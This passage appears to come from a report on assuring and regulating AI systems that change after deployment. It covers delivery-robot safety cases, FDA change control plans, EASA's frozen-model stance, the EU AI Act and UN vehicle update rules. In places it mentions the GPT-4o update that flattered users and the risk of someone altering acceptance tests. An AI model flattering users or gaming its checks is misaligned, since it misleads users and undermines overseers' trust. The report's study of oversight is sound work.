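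Adapting without changing parameters has limits when the change is new. Xing and colleagues also cut one of the drone's propellers, which its training hadn't covered. Its average position error was 52 centimetres at first, 24 after two rounds of learning from real flights, and eventually 12. For damage like that, the drone needed new parameters. All of these experiments measured how well the machines flew or walked, and none tested whether they were safe around people.

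Updates that compensate for a change also differ from updates that seek better performance. A robot on ice may have to adjust immediately, but an update that would make it faster can wait for the next batch. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. If a delivery robot's speed increased by the same amount, its stopping distance on dry stone would grow from 0.34 to about 4.5 metres.

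### Deciding conditions

A company can start by comparing how long a new condition lasts with how long a tested update takes. If the condition lasts longer than the update takes, and the system can run more slowly or stay indoors in the meantime, the company has little reason to use online learning. If the condition will end before the update arrives, the company should ask whether a locked model could recognise it. Online learning makes sense for the remaining conditions, provided the system can measure its errors quickly and a verified fallback controller can keep it safe.

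For the delivery fleet, this suggests updating the detector and the braking policy in batches every few weeks, and more often in autumn. The company should train the policy on dry stone, grit, snow and ice so that it can recognise each surface. While on the street, the robots need to learn only a small correction to their model of how they brake, within fixed limits. If more than one row of the table applies, the company should choose the most cautious option.

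| Condition | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change over weeks or months | Supervised batch updates, with the interval set by c and k | New street layouts |
| A mistake can cause serious injury, and live data reveal it too slowly | Supervised batch updates with a separate estimate of the added risk | Braking near people |
| Correct answers arrive late or never | Batch updates, with people labelling the data | Pedestrian detection |
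| Known conditions come and go within a trip | A locked model that recognises them | Dry stone, grit and ice |
| A new condition appears during a mission, errors are measurable at once, and a fallback can keep the system safe | Online learning of a few parameters within fixed limits | An unexpectedly heavy load |
| A new condition appears, and no fallback can keep the system safe in it | Avoid the condition until a tested update is ready | Tram tracks under deep snow |
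| Feedback arrives within hours, and users can undo mistakes | Frequent automated batch updates, with some tests independent of the reward | Code suggestions |
| New candidates are about as likely to be worse as better | Keep the incumbent | The aspirin rules from the stroke data |

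## Making the safety case and getting approval for a system that changes

A safety case normally describes one version of a system. If the delivery company updates its detector every few weeks and lets each robot correct its braking model on the street, a case written for the March version is out of date by April. The company could write a new case each time, or reassess only the parts that an update affects, as proposed in transfer assurance. But if it wants advance approval for future changes, it also has to argue that its process for making changes is safe.

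### What the argument has to claim

The strongest claim engineers can make about a single version is that they have checked every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A large table gives the right advice for every combination of distances, angles and speeds on a grid, but tables for the full systems are too big for the computers on board. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table. Engineers run the network on every point of the grid and store its mistakes in a second, much smaller table, which overrides the network in flight.

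In the best designs, the network matched at least 97% of the original table. Together, the network and the second table were correct at every grid point and took up almost a thousandth of the space for the horizontal system, and less than a tenth for the vertical one. A large enough second table can correct even a poor network. After retraining, engineers could therefore repeat the check and rebuild the second table, and the central claim of the safety case would hold again.

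This works because the original table defines the right answer. The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the values between them. No table lists the right action for every pavement, so the delivery company has to rely on a statistical claim, such as the upper bound of 1.3 serious injuries per million trips for its retrained candidate.

A claim about the update process covers versions that don't exist yet. For example, the company might claim that, apart from a stated number of wrongly accepted updates, every version it releases will cause at most 1.5 serious injuries per million trips. It would support this claim with the acceptance test, the error budget and the record of earlier updates.

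Both kinds of claim depend on assumptions that can stop being true, so the safety case should also state which events would make it invalid. For the robots, these could include a new kind of weather or a change to the acceptance test. Without this list, the company could keep citing an argument after the facts behind it had changed.

### A safety case for the delivery robots

The top claim could be that the fleet causes at most 1.7 serious injuries per million trips, averaged over a year, as long as none of the listed events occurs. Four smaller claims would support it.

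| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The version in service causes at most 1.3 serious injuries per million trips | Simulated hazardous scenes and replays of ordinary trips |
| Later versions will cause at most 1.5, apart from an average of 0.05 wrongly accepted updates a year | A fixed acceptance test, an error budget and fresh test data for each candidate |
| Online learning can't make the robots unsafe | It can change only the braking estimate, and the fallback controller doesn't use that estimate |
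| The company will remove any harmful fault within 90 days | Monitoring, rollback rehearsals and a rule for when to roll back |

The limit in the top claim has to be higher than 1.5 because the process will sometimes fail. Let r be the limit for an accepted version, q the expected number of wrongly accepted updates a year, and R the injury rate that such an update could cause. If a fault lasts for T million trips and the fleet makes N million trips a year, the average rate is at most about

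r + q(R − r)T/N.

With r = 1.5, q = 0.05, R = 10, T = 0.9 (90 days of trips) and N = 3.65, this comes to 1.6 per million. If the company made 12 updates a year and accepted a 5% chance of error each time, q could be as high as 0.6, which would raise the result to 2.8 per million. The top claim therefore depends as much on the error budget as on the test of any one version.

The 90-day figure is fairly easy to defend. A fault that caused 10 injuries per million trips would cause about nine in that time. Even a crude rule, such as rolling back after three serious injuries within 90 days, would catch it more than 99% of the time. At the usual rate of 1 per million, the rule would cause an unnecessary rollback in about 6% of 90-day periods. The company would investigate each injury without waiting for the third.

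R is much harder to defend because it describes the worst version that could pass the test by mistake. A physical speed limit helps because it restricts how hard a robot can hit someone. If R were 50 instead of 10, the average would rise to 2.1 and the top claim would fail.

The list of events that void the argument should say what the company will do about each one:

| Event | How the company would notice | Response |
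|---|---|---|
| Robots meet a surface or weather that the tests didn't cover | Braking measurements fall outside the tested range | Limit the robots to 0.5 metres per second, or keep them indoors |
| The fallback takes over on more than 1 trip in 100 | Daily count | Stop the online learning and restore the last tested braking model |
| Someone is seriously injured in a kind of scene missing from the list | Incident review | Stop updates until engineers have revised the list and retested |
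| The company fits a new camera or raises the top speed | Engineering records | Recalculate stopping distances and verify the fallback again |
| Someone alters the acceptance test, or the error budget runs out | Access logs and the budget record | Release nothing more until a person has approved a new process |

### Revising the case between missions or continuously

The company can revise the safety argument at set times or let software update it from operating data. In 2020, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues proposed a "dynamic assurance case" that people revise between missions. Their example was an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. During a mission, software can estimate how likely the aircraft is to stay close to the centre line, and this estimate can trigger a response such as slowing down.

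Revising the safety case between missions lets people change the reasoning itself. Suppose a robot injures someone who was lying on the pavement. Engineers can add that situation to the hazard list, write a new claim about it and decide what evidence the claim needs. This takes days, and the company may have to restrict the robots until the gap in the old argument is closed.

Software that revises the safety case continuously works faster, but it can only change the numbers in an argument that people have already written. It can check whether a stated assumption still holds. For example, if the fallback takes over on 1 trip in 100 and there are about 10,000 trips a day, it takes over about 100 times a day, and a doubling would be obvious within a day. The software can't identify a hazard that nobody considered, such as people lying down.

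It also can't establish the most important claim. After a month and 300,000 trips without a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the serious injury rate is 10 per million trips. Lowering that bound to 1.5 per million would take 2 million such trips, or 200 days. If the company updates the policy every month and restarts the count each time, the bound from live trips will never get that low. Carrying the old count over would assume that the new version is no worse, which the company would have to argue separately.

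Continuous revision can be dangerous if good results automatically relax the limits. For example, a mild November might raise the calculated confidence just before the first snow. It would be safer to let the software lower speeds or stop learning without approval, but require a person to approve any decision to raise speeds or resume learning.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US medical regulation has an established way to approve changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The FDA's summary of the August version describes the same three parts:

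1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

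The third part addresses a problem that the GPT-4o update illustrated, in which changes that had looked beneficial separately did harm in combination.

The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in law. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December version, explains that Congress added a section on such plans to the main US law on medical devices. That section covers all devices, not just those that use AI. A plan is optional and should include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

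### Working through an example

One example in the FDA's guidance is patient-monitoring software. Consider a simplified case, with invented figures. Suppose such software tracks the heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of patients in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when someone is deteriorating. It gives 20 false alarms per 100 patient-days, and nurses have begun to ignore its alarms.

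The maker's plan allows only one kind of change, retraining the model on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The protocol requires a test on 1,000 patients who deteriorated, none from the training data. The model's sensitivity is the share of these patients for whom it sounds the alarm. A new version passes if the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is at least 90% and false alarms fall to 15 or fewer. According to the impact assessment, the main benefit is that nurses will respond to more alarms, and the main risk is that the model will miss patients unlike those in the new data. To reduce that risk, the protocol also requires separate results for each age group.

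| What the maker does | Does the plan cover it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model, which detects 920 of the 1,000 patients and gives 14 false alarms | Yes, because the lower bound on sensitivity is 90.6% | The maker records the change and releases it |
| Retrains the model, which detects 905 and gives 12 false alarms | No, because the lower bound is 89.0% | The maker can't release it under the plan |
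| Gets a good result from 300 patients instead of 1,000 | No, because it didn't follow the protocol | The maker has to run the full test or assess the change under the ordinary rules |
| Finds that the model can predict deterioration 15 minutes ahead, and wants to advertise this | No, because the plan doesn't describe this use | The maker probably needs a new submission |
| Wants to lower the required sensitivity to 85% | No, because this changes the plan itself | The maker generally needs a new submission |

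The model in the second row detected 90.5% of patients and gave the fewest false alarms, so the maker might be tempted to release it. The plan prevents its release only because it set the pass mark in advance and stated it as a lower bound.

According to the FDA, a change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules for device changes. Some changes need only a record in the company's own files, but most will need a new submission, because the plan contains only changes that were significant enough to need one. A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. After a significant change outside the plan, the maker has to establish the plan again for the changed device.

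### Automatic and local updates

As the first section explained, a plan should state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether all devices will change in the same way. The FDA therefore doesn't rule out devices that adapt by themselves, but these details affect how much evidence the maker needs.

Suppose the patient monitor runs in 200 hospitals. With a global update, the maker tests one new model on 1,000 patients. If each copy adapts to its hospital's patients, there are 200 new models to test. A hospital with 50 suitable patients a year would need 20 years to repeat the test on its own data. Even if every hospital had enough data, 200 tests with a 5% error rate could wrongly accept 10 models on average.

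The maker could instead test the adaptation method in advance, for example by running it on past data from 40 hospitals and checking the result in each. If all 40 results were acceptable, the share of hospitals where the method does harm could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. It would help to limit what the software can adapt, perhaps to the alarm threshold within a tested range. If an automatic update fails a test, the software should keep the old model, because nobody may be watching.

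On the FDA's 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it cleared or approved before those changes. This rule matters over longer periods because small losses in performance can add up. If ten successive devices were each allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall by ten points without any single comparison failing. Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep", and Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it in their 2021 work on approval rules for medical software. The FDA's rule stops changes under a plan from adding to the loss, but it doesn't stop the loss from one authorised device to the next. The delivery company's fixed baseline for serious injuries serves a similar purpose.

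### Aviation: a frozen model

European aviation regulators have taken a stricter position on online learning. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" but excludes "online learning processes". Because the paper is guidance for early applicants, this exclusion does not make online learning illegal, but it does mean that EASA offers no route to approval for it.

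Issue 02 has other limits. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning, and it excludes Level 3 systems, which act without a person directly overseeing them. A delivery drone that flew without direct oversight, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning and adapted in flight would fall outside it for three reasons.

EASA limits the functions for which it will approve even a frozen model. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA says it will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B if they use supervised learning, and will accept those that use unsupervised learning only at level D.

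In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. Operators would have to define performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

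These are still proposals. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

EASA published a draft of Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) listed reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems as the additions. It didn't list online learning. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a system may learn in flight, because engineers can train a policy that way in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

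EASA's caution is partly due to how aviation normally assures software. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't trace a learned model this way, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet particular requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that the first dedicated aviation standard for AI, ED-324, was still in development, with a target date of December 2026. It is reasonable for EASA to postpone models that change while the industry is still agreeing on how to assure fixed ones. The drawback is that an aircraft with a damaged wing can't use a learned correction that might have helped, unless engineers trained and tested it beforehand.

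In the meantime, authorities can ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, as EASA (2026) suggests in a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is more permissive. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

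Three provisions deal with later changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.
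- Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The Act therefore allows online learning in principle, as long as the provider describes the possible changes beforehand. For the delivery robots, an assessor can check a description such as "the braking estimate may vary between these two values, and the fallback doesn't use it". "The robot will improve with experience" is too vague to check, because almost any change in behaviour would fit it.

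The provision on feedback loops applies to the robots that stopped using a ramp after two unlucky trips. The company could satisfy it by sending a few robots up the ramp every week to keep collecting data. But Article 15(4) doesn't specify how much worse an update may make a system, or how often a provider may wrongly accept one. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but doesn't require a verified fallback controller.

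As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to, at the latest, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A developer should check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own safety laws, but regulators have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules for those sectors. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Although this general EU law allows for learning after approval, the aviation proposals it has led to do not.

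### Vehicle software updates

United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries outside the US apply, focus on how a manufacturer manages updates. Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system that an approval authority has assessed. The authority's certificate for the system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects anything the authority originally approved and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing the update.

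The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an installation is interrupted. This requirement does not cover a harmful model that installs correctly, so the manufacturer needs separate monitoring to find one.

Regulation No. 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. A retrained driving model sent to every car clearly fits this definition, but a car that adjusts its own parameters while driving fits it poorly, because it receives no package and nobody has assigned the result a version number. In January 2026 a UN working group endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service, so authorities can examine more than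 the update process.

### Where the regimes agree and differ

All four regimes allow batch updates, and each distinguishes changes the developer can manage alone from those that need fresh approval. They differ most on learning in operation.

| Regime | Learning in operation | When a change needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Possible if an authorised plan covers it | Usually when a significant change falls outside the plan |
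| EASA's guidance and proposals | Outside the guidance, and excluded by the 2025 proposal | When aviation's ordinary rules for changes require it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allowed, with controls on feedback loops | When an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | No specific provision | When an update affects an approved system |

The delivery company's plan to make small braking corrections within fixed limits would fit the first and third regimes fairly well. In aviation, the company would have to replace those corrections with a locked model that recognises each surface.

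### Does approving a process show that it works?

Critics can object that under these regimes, and under change control plans in particular, regulators approve a process without evidence of its results. When the FDA authorises a plan, the changed model doesn't exist yet, and the maker later tests it without the FDA checking the outcome. A regulator might well have approved OpenAI's release process in advance, and OpenAI followed that process when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

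A good plan includes performance criteria as well as a process. The FDA requires the changed device to meet criteria set in advance, so there is evidence about each new version before its release, although the maker produces that evidence. Fully reviewing every update would also leave known faults, such as late braking on ice, in service for longer.

This answers the part of the objection about missing tests, but not the part about wrong tests. Li and colleagues' driving planners sometimes improved on an offline measure while driving worse in simulation, and they would have passed under a plan that used the offline measure as its pass mark. Only results from service can show whether a plan's tests predict what happens afterwards.

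Regulators could ask for those results. Before each update, the delivery company could forecast an upper limit for the following month's minor collisions, which the total should exceed only 5% of the time, and report the actual total afterwards. If the forecasts were sound, three or more of a year's 12 totals would exceed their limits in only about 2% of years. The company could add "three missed forecasts in a year" to the events that void its safety case. Williams and colleagues similarly checked their forecasts of language models' misbehaviour against live traffic. A month's total of serious injuries will usually be zero whether the forecast was right or wrong, so for these the regulator would still have to judge the simulations and the assumptions behind them.
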